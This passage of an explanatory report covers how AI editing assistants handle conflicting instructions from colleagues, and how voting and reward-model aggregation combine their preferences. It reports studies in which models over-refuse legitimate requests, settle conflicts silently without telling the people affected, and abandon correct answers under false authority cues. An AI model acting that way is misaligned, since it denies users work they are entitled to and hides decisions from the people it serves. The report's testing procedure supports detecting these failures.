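| GPT-4.1 nano | 31 | 72 | 78 |

The middle column is the better guide for a team. In the last column, the model gets a second attempt after the checker shows it which tests failed, and the final score uses those same tests. Code can count words or look for a closing phrase, but Ben's instructions about misleading claims have no such test. The gains in the middle column are still large for the two weaker models and about five points for the stronger ones.

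Most of Harness-MU's extra computation comes from additional model calls. Fan and colleagues measured this on a different task, controlling who may see confidential information. Harness-MU made about 51 calls per scenario, compared with six for a single model, and processed five times as much text. It still finished slightly sooner, in 131 seconds compared with 148, because the Workers run at the same time.

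Harness-MU's design would need to change for a shared document. It writes a separate reply to each person, but Ana, Ben and Chloe need one announcement. Something would have to merge the Workers' drafts, and the conflict could return during the merge.

Harness-MU also treats its list of authority levels as correct. If the list ranks the head of sales above Ben on everything, the software will restore the false speed claim more reliably than a model that loses track of the levels. The list has only one level per person, so dividing authority by subject would require a list for each subject and a way to sort the edits, probably another judgement by a model. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated staff don't capture unclear delegation or informal authority, both common in offices.

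### What else sways a model

Even with a good list, a model may respond to things that should make no difference, and the order of the instructions has one of the largest effects. Laddha and colleagues gave models two incompatible instructions and kept the wording fixed while changing how they were delivered. When both were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed one of them followed the first, depending on the model. When they were in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did. So if an editor gathers all the comments into one message from top to bottom, Ben could lose an argument because his comment was lower down.

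Job titles have a less consistent effect. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Geng and colleagues put two conflicting instructions in one message and attributed each to a source. The figures are the percentage of replies that followed the higher-status source, excluding replies that satisfied neither instruction. The researchers paired every source with each instruction equally often, so a model that ignored the sources would score 50%.

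| Sources | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive against intern | 54 | 32 | 70 |
| Article in *Nature* against personal blog | 57 | 37 | 73 |
| Majority against minority | 66 | 62 | 78 |

The researchers stress that these cues influenced the models more than the official difference between the system and user roles. For colleagues who all share the user role, 50 is the more useful comparison. On that measure, a claim of majority support swayed all three models, but Claude sided with the intern about twice as often as with the chief executive. In July, Zeng, Lee and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 (*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, 2026). Those models followed the higher-status source's instruction in 31% to 61% of all replies.

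Job titles can still reduce a model's accuracy when they conflict with the rule for who has authority. Yang and colleagues told the models that authority depended on who owned the task, and gave the most authority to the person with the most junior title. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, while GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B hardly changed. If Ana had delegated the speed claim to an intern, one model might therefore be slightly less likely than another to follow the intern.

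Stating the relationship outright seems to help. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a January 2026 experiment with pairs of models, describing a partner's credentials had no clear effect, but telling a model that it was the trainee and should give its partner's judgement significant weight worked better. By the same logic, "Ben decides legal wording" should work better than "Ben has practised law for 18 years".

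Models treat claims about facts differently from instructions. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and added a note crediting a wrong answer to a "verified source". Seven of the models abandoned between 45% and 88% of the answers they had previously got right. A user who claimed to be an expert usually had less influence. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found that authority figures could also sway three small models towards wrong medical answers. If Chloe pastes in "a verified test shows this is the fastest", the assistant may believe it more readily than it believes Ben, so it should open the test report before relying on her claim.

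Tone may matter less than people expect. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) reports that replacing "I might be wrong" with "I am certain" barely changed a Qwen model's answers. But the task was a simple one about colours, and the result may not hold for a long, angry comment, which contains much more than a statement of confidence.

Telling a model to ignore status doesn't reliably stop it from giving in to authority. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), such instructions changed deference to authority by only 1% or 2% in small Llama and Qwen models. The GPT models were easier to control.

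Collaborators may never find out that any of this has happened. Laddha and colleagues searched for phrases that flag a conflict or hedge the answer, and found them in at most 2.92% of replies. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles of equal authority. The models acknowledged the conflict 72% of the time when asked directly whether the roles were compatible, but mentioned it in only 22% of their replies to ordinary tasks. Of the replies that looked like compromises, 35% leaned to one side. Ana could easily read such a reply without knowing that Ben had asked for something else.

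### A test for a team's own assistant

These scores are for specific models and prompts, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since Yang and colleagues ran their tests. An editing product also adds its own instructions, which the team usually can't see. The team will learn more from a small test of the assistant it uses.

A test should first check that the assistant receives everyone's instructions. In *Worse Together* (2026), agents representing different simulated users worked together to book lodgings or order food. One user's special request was nearly always sent to the agent that would place the order, but that agent had received it by the time it acted in only 47% to 67% of cases. Agents honoured 56% to 68% of the requests they had received and 19% to 36% of those they had not. If an assistant can't read resolved comments in a shared document, for example, a better policy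 for deciding whose instructions to follow won't help it follow those comments.

The test itself could go like this:

1. Choose five past disagreements that the team's list of decision rights clearly settles. Some should go to the lawyer and some to the writer.
2. Write each in 16 versions by changing four things: which of the two names belongs to the person with the right to decide, whether that person is senior or junior to the other, whose instruction comes first, and whose tone is forceful. The right answer depends only on who has the right to decide.
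3. Add five pairs of requests that don't conflict, each in four versions. The assistant should carry out both requests.
4. Run every version in a fresh copy of the document with memory turned off, so that one answer can't influence the next.
5. Have someone mark the results without knowing which version produced them.

The pairs that don't conflict are there to catch excessive caution. Three of the 13 models that Li and Shi tested failed more than half their cases, almost entirely by refusing legitimate requests. A model like that could score well on a test made up only of conflicts.

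The marker should also record how each failure happened. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes failing to find the relevant instructions, choosing wrongly between them, and choosing correctly but not producing the right text. Each needs a different fix. For Ana's team, the errors worth counting are following the wrong person, satisfying neither, carrying out the right decision badly, dropping a request that didn't conflict, and settling a conflict without telling anyone.

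In an invented tally, 62 of the 80 replies to conflicting requests follow the right person, 11 follow the wrong one and three satisfy neither, for instance by writing "among the fastest". In the other four, the assistant deletes the claim from the summary but leaves it in the headline. Only eight of the 80 mention that someone wanted the opposite. Of the 20 replies to compatible requests, three leave out one of the requests.

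A success rate of 62 in 80, or 78%, might seem tolerable until the team breaks it down.

| The person with the right to decide was | Correct replies |
|---|---|
| listed first / listed last | 37 of 40 / 25 of 40 |
| senior / junior | 34 of 40 / 28 of 40 |
| forceful / mild | 32 of 40 / 30 of 40 |
| called Ben / called Chloe | 31 of 40 / 31 of 40 |

The assistant is mostly following the order of the page. To check that this isn't luck, the team can match each reply with the one from the same version in the opposite order, which gives 40 pairs. Suppose both replies are right in 24 pairs and both wrong in two. In 13 the assistant is right only when the correct person comes first, and in one only when that person comes last. If order made no difference, a split as uneven as 13 to one would turn up about twice in a thousand tests. (Since the same five disagreements keep recurring, the evidence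 is a little weaker than that.)

The result for rank is less clear. If the assistant is right only for the senior person in nine pairs and only for the junior person in three, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in seven. The team should test more disagreements before concluding that the assistant favors senior people. The gap for tone is too small to act on.

Ana could label the requests and run the test again with five new disagreements, because a fix that works on the old ones may not work on others. She could also have the assistant prepare important edits twice, with the requests in opposite orders, and ask a person whenever the results differ. In this example, this check would flag 14 of the 40 pairs and take twice the computation, but it could miss the two pairs in which the assistant was wrong both times.

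The team should repeat the test whenever its supplier changes the model, because a newer model isn't always better at this. On Muses-Bench's selection task, GPT-5.1 scored 94.5 and its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 57.1.

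## Combining feedback from people of equal standing

A team can mark an assistant's answer as right or wrong only if someone in the dispute has the right to decide, and often nobody does. If Ana, Ben and Chloe agree that they each have an equal say in the announcement's style and layout, the assistant needs an aggregation rule. This is a procedure, such as a vote or an average, that turns several people's preferences into one choice.

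### Counting edits or counting people

An assistant that learns from a pool of edits already has an aggregation rule, although probably nobody chose it. Suppose a team has made 50 edits to the way its announcements address the reader. Chloe made 40 of them, always changing "the customer" to "you". Ana made six and Ben made four, always changing "you" to "the customer". If every edit has the same weight, Chloe's edits carry 80% of the total and "you" wins, even though two of the three people prefer "the customer".

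The assistant could instead divide each person's single vote among their edits, so that each of Chloe's 40 edits counts for 1/40 of a vote and each of Ben's four counts for 1/4. A mistake by Ben would then count ten times as much as a mistake by Chloe. It's safer to infer what each person wants from their edits, and then count each person once.

Chloe may have made more edits only because she spends more time in the document. People also correct what they dislike, so once the assistant switches to "you", the next 50 edits could all come from Ana and Ben, because Chloe has nothing left to change. An assistant that followed the latest batch of edits would keep switching back and forth even though nobody had changed their mind.

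*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that contributors who understand how a system pools feedback can influence it by choosing which comparisons to supply as well as how to answer them. If the assistant counts people rather than edits, making more edits gives nobody extra influence, but the assistant has to know which accounts belong to the same person. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) discusses false-name-proofness, the property that nobody can gain by taking part under several accounts. If Ben edits from a laptop and a phone and also has an agent with its own account, he should still have one vote.

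When there are only two options, majority voting has a strong mathematical justification. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule with four properties, which List sets out in *Social Choice Theory*. The rule works for any combination of votes, treats all voters alike, and treats both options alike. The fourth property is that switching a vote to an option never hurts that option and breaks a tie in its favour.

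A team may have good reasons to drop one of these properties. If Chloe has to answer every customer who finds the text cold, she has more at stake than Ben. List describes Brighouse and Fleurbaey's result that weighting each vote by the voter's stake gives the greatest total satisfaction. A team might also treat the options unequally, for instance by leaving a joke out unless everyone wants it.

### Three openings and no winner

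With three options, majority voting can fail to produce a winner. Ana's opening paragraph is X, Ben's is Y and Chloe's is Z, and all three people rank the paragraphs as they did earlier.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Y | Z | X |
| Chloe | Z | X | Y |

Ana, Ben and Chloe are choosing between three openings for a shared document, X, Y and Z. Ana and Chloe prefer X to Y, Ana and Ben prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Chloe prefer Z to X, so every opening loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. An anonymous log of edits produced the same cycle, and adding the editors' names doesn't remove it.

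An assistant could easily miss the problem if it puts two openings to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, because this method always produces a winner. But that winner is always the opening left out of the first vote. If the assistant starts with X and Y, X wins and then loses to Z. If it starts with Y and Z, the final winner is X, and if it starts with X and Z, the final winner is Y. The team would see two honest votes and have no reason to suspect that the order had decided the result.

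If each of three people were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three options, a cycle would appear in 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6%. List explains that the chance rises with more people and more options, but can be much lower when people's views have even a little in common. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that a cycle somewhere in a group's preferences becomes almost certain as the group grows. This result is relevant to developers who collect feedback from large groups, but it is for general preferences and doesn't assume that people think alike.

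Cycles can't occur if the options fit on a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The length of the summary seems to fit this pattern. If Ana wants 80 words, Chloe 120 and Ben 200, and each prefers lengths closer to their own, 120 beats both alternatives. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the middle person's favourite always beats every alternative.

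But Ben may want either the full legal conditions or none, because including only half of them would mislead people. He would then rank the lengths 200, 80, 120 words. If Chloe would rather have 200 words than 80, the three lengths form the same cycle as the openings.

### Arrow's theorem and what to give up

A cleverer rule than majority voting might seem to be the answer. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can have everything people would reasonably ask of it. His theorem concerns rules that combine the rankings of two or more people, over at least three options, into one group ranking. No such rule satisfies all five of these conditions:

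1. **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. **Ordering.** The group ranking is complete and consistent, so if the group ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
3. **Weak Pareto principle.** If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
4. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of X against Y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
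5. **Non-dictatorship.** There is no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting on pairs fails only the ordering condition. Asking for a single winner instead of a full ranking doesn't help much, because a similar theorem covers that case, as Conitzer and colleagues note.

Most familiar voting methods fail to satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Borda count, for example, gives an option points according to its place in each person's ranking. With two points for a first place and one for a second, X, Y and Z get three points each. Suppose the assistant then adds W, a slightly worse version of Ben's opening, and everyone ranks it directly below Y.

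| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| W | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Y now wins, although nobody wants W and nobody has changed their mind about the other three. Under other voting rules, adding a copy of an option can make that option lose. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split evenly and the Indian restaurant wins with 48% of first choices. An assistant can write ten near-copies of a paragraph in a minute, so a team that votes on drafts should merge near-copies and close the list before anybody ranks the drafts.

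Giving up the ordering condition lets the assistant report that there is no winner, which is honest but leaves the paragraph unwritten. Relaxing the condition slightly, so that strict preferences have to be consistent but ties don't, gains very little. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that some set of people can then decide together, and each of them can block a decision. Three colleagues may not mind having a veto each, but if everyone in a company of 300 had one, an announcement would probably never be finished.

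The Pareto principle is the hardest to abandon, although List mentions one sensible exception. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning, so their agreement depends on beliefs that can't both be right. Similarly, if Ana and Ben both want the launch date in the first sentence but have different dates in mind, the assistant shouldn't rely on their agreement.

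The team could also give one person a decision right over the opening and rotate that right from one announcement to the next. Or it could collect scores as well as rankings, which Arrow's framework doesn't cover. But then it has to assume that Ben's eight out of ten means the same as Ana's, and people may inflate their scores.

For finished drafts, giving up independence is probably the least damaging option, but the team should agree on a voting rule before it sees the rankings. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting methods produce three different winners. Anyone who saw the votes first could choose the method that favoured their own draft.

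A rule that treats all people equally and all options equally can break the tie between X, Y and Z only by chance, because the three rankings are symmetrical. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called a maximal lottery, in which the group draws an option at random. The odds are set so that no single option or other lottery would beat the lottery by majority preference on average. An option that beats all the others is certain to be chosen, and here each opening has a one-in-three chance. Drawing lots is quick and fair, and it doesn't imply that the team agreed, though it's a strange way to choose a sentence.

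### Voting one sentence at a time

Sentences in a document also have to be consistent with one another. Suppose the team votes on three statements: "the tests passed", "if the tests passed, we can promise a date" and "we promise a date". Everyone accepts that the company should promise a date if the first two statements are true, and otherwise shouldn't.

| | The tests passed | If they passed, we can promise a date | We promise a date |
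|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent. Ben thinks the tests passed but knows that a supplier could still cause a delay. Chloe would promise a date after a pass, but she thinks the tests failed. However, an announcement that combines the majority's answers contradicts itself: the tests passed, a pass is enough to promise a date, and the company won't promise one.

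In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent statements, the combined statement that both are true, and its negation. It applies to rules that accept any combination of consistent individual views, give every person the same influence, and treat every statement in the same way, so that the group's answer to each depends only on people's answers to it. No such rule can guarantee a group view that answers every question, never contradicts itself and includes everything that follows from it. According to Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, this was the first of many such theorems, and later researchers generalised it into what they now regard as the field's central result.

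Contradictions can also build up over time. In an example from List and Pettit, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to vote on whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide. A team that accepts one suggestion on Monday and another on Thursday can end up in the same position.

There are several ways out, and each has a price.

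| Remedy | Result in the example | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the first two statements and let them settle the third | The announcement promises a date | Two of the three people oppose the promise |
| Keep the vote against a date and change one of the reasons | No date, and the reasons fit | The announcement denies something most of the team believes |
| Let one person settle the whole paragraph | A date if Ana decides, none if Ben or Chloe does | The three no longer have an equal say |
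| Discuss the matter until the views fit together | A date, if Chloe reads the test report and changes her mind | It takes time and may not work |
| Include only statements with very wide support | The announcement contains none of the three | The paragraph is empty |

Voting on the reasons first lets the team explain its decision, but it can produce a result that everybody opposes. List and Pettit describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet a vote on the reasons would lead them to make it because each condition has two supporters. The team also has to agree which statements are reasons and which are conclusions, and people who dislike the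 result have a motive to dispute that classification.

For the last remedy, List proved that a group avoids contradictions if it accepts only statements that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support, where *k* is the number of statements. With three statements, this means more than two thirds, so Ana, Ben and Chloe would have to be unanimous. With ten statements, it means more than 90%.

The assistant could put whole paragraphs to a vote instead of sentences. Each paragraph would be consistent if one person had approved all of it, but three paragraphs can form a cycle just as three openings can. It is more practical to let people vote on sentences, have the assistant check the result for contradictions, and name one person to resolve any it finds. List and Pettit suggest that this person's power could be limited to contradictions and open to appeal, which would preserve most of the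 group's equality.

### What a developer gets by pooling comparisons

Developers who train models on feedback from many people also combine preferences, usually without holding anything that looks like a vote. They do this in the training step described earlier, which turns people's choices between two replies into one score. It is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the program that gives the score is a reward model. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that someone prefers text *a* to text *b* depends only on the difference between their scores *r*:

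*P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)*

In the Bradley-Terry model, two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises that chance to 73%. The model gives each text a single score, regardless of who is judging it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They proved that when people differ in ways the data doesn't record, pooling their comparisons amounts to a Borda count.

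For example, suppose five copywriters compare every pair of the three openings. Three write for existing customers and rank the openings X, Y, Z. The other two write for shops and rank them Y, Z, X. The developer pools their answers without names and fits one score to each opening, which gives Z a score of 0, X 1.24 and Y 1.55.

| Comparison | Copywriters who chose the first | The fitted model's prediction |
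|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 60% | 42% |
| X against Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y against Z | 100% | 82% |

Three of the five people rank X first, and X beats both other openings, but the model scores Y higher. Although the model's individual predictions are poor, their averages are exactly right. In both columns, X wins an average of 60% of its comparisons, Y wins 70% and Z wins 20%. The model ranks the openings by this average, which is the Borda count on a different scale.

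This always happens, as a short proof in Halpern and colleagues' survey makes clear. At the best fit, a tiny change to any text's score can't improve the predictions overall. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every text *a*,

*Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b)*

where *p(a, b)* is the share of people who chose *a* over *b*, and a text's comparison with itself counts as half a win on both sides. The right side is the text's Borda count. The left side gets larger whenever *r(a)* does, so a text with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The proof assumes plentiful data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model free to give each text any score.

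A Borda count favours texts that nearly everyone finds acceptable over texts that some people love and others hate. A team may want that for refund instructions, but critics complain that it rewards blandness, which would weaken an opening paragraph.

The rule also takes little account of how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so training on everyone's pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This spares most users a moment's reading, but a few may lose their chance of going to college. Pooling does rank the options by average benefit if hidden differences affect every option in much the same way. But the researchers proved that, in general, no method can always recover that ranking from pooled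 comparisons, however many it has.

Keeping track of which answers came from the same person helps. With one comparison from each person, a group that doesn't care looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views, because both produce a 50–50 result. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the kinds of people in the group and how many there are of each.

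Another approach is to train a model whose scores show where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that gave each text a range of scores instead of a single number. In the training data, some people had compared replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary model trained on this mixture scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. A model that used the bottom of each reply's range did so for 13%, and it was only slightly less accurate at recognising helpful replies (66% against 68%). A team's assistant could use a wide range as a sign that someone strongly objects to a phrase that most of the team likes.

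Developers can also choose a different voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that if developers replace each set of answers with the majority's choice before training, the model ranks texts by how many others they beat. Under this rule, X wins the copywriters' comparison. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed training objectives that imitate several voting rules, so a developer can pick one deliberately. Conitzer and colleagues propose asking a small jury to rank each set of replies, then combining the rankings with a stated rule before training. Other people could then see the rule and object to it.

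Recent work also describes when the problem is small. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025 that RLHF does respect majorities if only one person judges each pair. Team editing is similar, since usually only one person changes a given sentence. But if only Chloe compared two openings, the data contain nothing about what Ana and Ben think of them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites another 2025 result by Shirali and colleagues, which shows that the gap between pooled training and a plain average of individuals' choice probabilities depends on how widely their preferences vary.

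### When a score overrules everybody

A pooled reward model respects unanimity if it can set each text's score independently. Real reward models have to score texts they have never seen, so they rely on features of the text and can fail to respect unanimity. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests such models against two axioms, or basic requirements, from voting theory. If everyone prefers one text to another, the preferred text should score higher. If the model can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, it should produce that ranking.

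They studied models whose score is a weighted sum of features and proved that the usual training methods can fail both requirements. A simplified version of their counterexample has three drafts.

| Draft | Detail | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

Two thirds of the readers value detail and clarity equally, so they rank the drafts A, B, C. The rest dislike detail and don't care about clarity, so they rank them C, B, A. In every pair, two thirds of the readers choose the more detailed draft. Detail falls by one from A to B and again from B to C, so it explains the votes by itself. The best-fitting model therefore has a weight of about 0.47 on detail and zero on clarity.

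Now suppose each draft has an almost identical copy. The copy of C loses a tiny amount of detail and gains a larger, but still small, amount of clarity. Every reader prefers it to C, some because it has less detail and the others because the extra clarity makes up for the lost detail. But if the differences are small enough, adding the copies barely changes the model's weights. The model still scores drafts almost entirely on detail, so it ranks the copy of C below C.

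Taking a majority vote on each pair before training meets the second requirement but not the first. Ge and colleagues proved that no weighted-sum rule can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the majority's preference in each pair. They then designed one that meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the text that beats the most others, as long as some set of weights could still produce the ranking and no unanimous preference is contradicted. Their results are theoretical and don't show that the rule trains better assistants.

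Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that many larger models have the same problem. Unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a small neural network of fixed width with limits on its settings. They explain that the model has a limited capacity for separating texts, which is used on differences that are large or come up often. The score may therefore not reflect a small improvement that everyone likes.

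They also found that, with weighted-sum scores and under further assumptions, unanimity holds if the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and the texts in each pair are equally far apart. Even then, majorities can still lose. No real collection of edits meets these conditions, but a developer could get closer by choosing which pairs people compare. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presented a practical training method that broke both requirements less often than the standard model, both on artificial data and on real data with missing comparisons and cycles.

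Thousands of raters rarely all agree, so a developer may see few cases where a score reverses a unanimous choice. But three colleagues often agree, so if Ana, Ben and Chloe all make the same change, the assistant should keep it without passing it through such a score.

### When one answer is right

All of this assumes that people want different things. If Ana, Ben and Chloe disagree about whether the product is faster than its rivals, they are making different guesses about the same fact, and the best rule is the one most likely to give the right answer. If a test report exists, the assistant should read it. Otherwise the team's guesses are evidence, and Condorcet also worked out how reliable that evidence is.

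Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a yes-or-no question that people answer independently, each with the same probability of being right, which is above one half but below 100%. A majority of an odd-numbered group is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If Ana, Ben and Chloe are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time. The effect reverses when each person is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, as non-experts might be on a tricky legal point, the majority is right 35% of the time.

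People are rarely equally reliable. Suppose an engineer who is right 95% of the time replaces Ben. A simple majority of the engineer, Ana and Chloe is right about 89% of the time, which is worse than asking the engineer alone. List explains that the best rule gives each vote a weight proportional to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the person's chance of being right. With natural logarithms, the engineer's weight is 2.94 and Ana's and Chloe's are 0.85 each, so the engineer outweighs the two of them together. Four colleagues as reliable as Ana would outweigh the engineer if they all agreed.

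The team may not know these probabilities. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate them without an answer key, and applied it to doctors' assessments of patients. The method first treats the most popular answer to each question as provisionally correct. It then estimates how often each person errs by that standard, uses those error rates to recalculate which answers are probably right, and repeats these two steps until the estimates settle. It can also distinguish different kinds of error. For example, if Ben catches every false claim but also rejects many true ones, his approval is stronger evidence than his objection. However, the method needs many questions that the same people have all answered, and a team of three may not have enough.

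Shared mistakes do more damage than a lack of data. Suppose Ana and Chloe take their facts from the same sales presentation, which is right 70% of the time, while Ben checks for himself and is right equally often. Ana and Chloe always agree, so the majority's answer is always the presentation's. It is right 70% of the time, compared with 78% if all three erred independently. Dawid and Skene's original method makes matters worse because it assumes that people do err independently. Starting from the majority's answers, it rates Ana and Chloe as perfect and Ben as right only 58% of the time, which is how often he happens to agree with the presentation.

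The assistant should ask where people got their answers and count independent sources instead of people. This matters more when colleagues use AI to look things up. If three colleagues ask the same model whether a product is the fastest, their answers should count as one source.

Weighting people by reliability makes no sense for matters of taste, but software can easily do it by mistake because it detects only that someone disagreed. Halpern and colleagues point out that standard training treats conflicting preferences as noisy reports of one underlying truth. An assistant that treated the choice between "you" and "the customer" this way would mark Ana and Ben's view as correct and Chloe's as an error. It would then give Chloe less weight in the next dispute about style just because she was outvoted in this one.

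## When people exaggerate their corrections to steer the assistant

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each tell the assistant how long the summary should be, and it averages their answers. Ana wants 80 words, Chloe 120 and Ben 200, so if they all answer honestly, the summary will be 133 words long. If Ben asks for 400 instead, the average rises to the 200 he wants. If the assistant takes the median, the middle request, it writes 120 words whether Ben asks for 200 or 400.

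Ana and Chloe can exaggerate too. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, describe Renault and Trannoy's result that once nobody can gain by changing their request, everyone who wants more than the average asks for the maximum the rule allows, and everyone who wants less asks for the minimum. At most one person asks for something in between, and that person gets their ideal. The length of the summary then depends on a limit that the designer may have chosen without much thought.

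| Longest request allowed | Ana asks for | Chloe asks for | Ben asks for | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words | 0 | 60 | 300 | 120 words |
| 400 words | 0 | 0 | 400 | 133 words |
| 600 words | 0 | 0 | 600 | 200 words |

With a limit of 400, the team gets the same summary it would have gotten if everyone had been honest. But an assistant that learned from the requests would conclude that two of the three people want no summary.

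### Why exaggeration doesn't move the median

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked, so that everyone likes a length less the further it is from their ideal. Ben wants more than 120 words, and as long as he asks for more than 120, the middle request stays where it is. He can move it only by asking for less than 120, which makes the summary shorter. Ana has the same problem in reverse, and Chloe already has what she wants. (With an even number of people, the assistant should always take the lower of the two middle requests, or always the higher, because averaging the two would bring back the reason to exaggerate.)

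*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes strategyproof rules as menus. The other people's requests determine which results Ben can get, and an honest request must get him the result he likes best from that menu. Under the median, he can get any length from 80 to 120 words, and an honest request gets him 120. Under the average, he can get 200 words only by lying about the length he wants.

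Dropping the highest and lowest requests before averaging is a common compromise, but it doesn't work very well. Suppose five people want 80, 100, 120, 160 and 200 words. Without the two extremes, the average is 127. The person who wants 160 can raise it to 140 by asking for 200. *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023) showed mathematically and in experiments that people keep exaggerating under such rules unless nearly all the requests are dropped.

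The median also stops being strategyproof if preferences aren't single-peaked. If Ben wants the summary to include all the legal conditions or none, and so prefers 80 words to 120, a median of 120 is his last choice. He can move the median to 80, his second choice, by asking for 80, but the assistant then wrongly infers that the lawyer likes short summaries.

### Several choices at once

People may also disagree about how to divide a summary among its parts, and taking the median length for each part separately can produce lengths that don't add up to the total. Puppe and Rollmann give an example about spending on public projects that applies equally well to a document. Suppose Ana and four colleagues have to divide 100 lines among three parts.

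| | Description | Conditions | Customer stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Colleague 1 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| Colleague 2 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| Colleague 3 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Colleague 4 | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Scaled up to 100 lines | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 |

The medians add up to only 80 lines, so the assistant increases each part by a quarter, which gives Ana more customer stories than she wants. If she asks for 35, 35 and 30 lines instead, the medians become 10, 10 and 30. The assistant doubles them to fill the space, and she gets the 20, 20 and 60 she wanted.

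Scaling causes the problem because it lets a request about one part change the others. If each part had its own space, and nobody's view of one part depended on the rest, separate medians would still be safe from exaggeration. That might be true of a summary's length and the number of headings, but probably not of its length and whether it includes every legal condition.

### Gibbard's theorem

The three openings don't lie on a line, so the assistant can't take a median. Suppose it holds a vote between Ana's opening and Ben's, and then between the winner and Chloe's. If everyone votes honestly, Chloe's opening wins, which is Ana's last choice. But if Ana votes for Ben's opening in the first round, it beats Chloe's in the second, and Ana gets her second choice. Her vote misleads an assistant that learns from it, even though she hasn't exaggerated anything.

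In 1973 Allan Gibbard proved that a broad class of procedures can't entirely remove opportunities to gain by exaggerating. His theorem covers any procedure that turns people's actions into one of three or more possible outcomes without using chance, when people may rank the outcomes in any way. Unless one person can dictate the outcome, someone's best action will sometimes depend on what the others do, so they can't be sure of doing as well as possible by considering only their own preferences. Mark Satterthwaite proved a similar result for voting rules in 1975.

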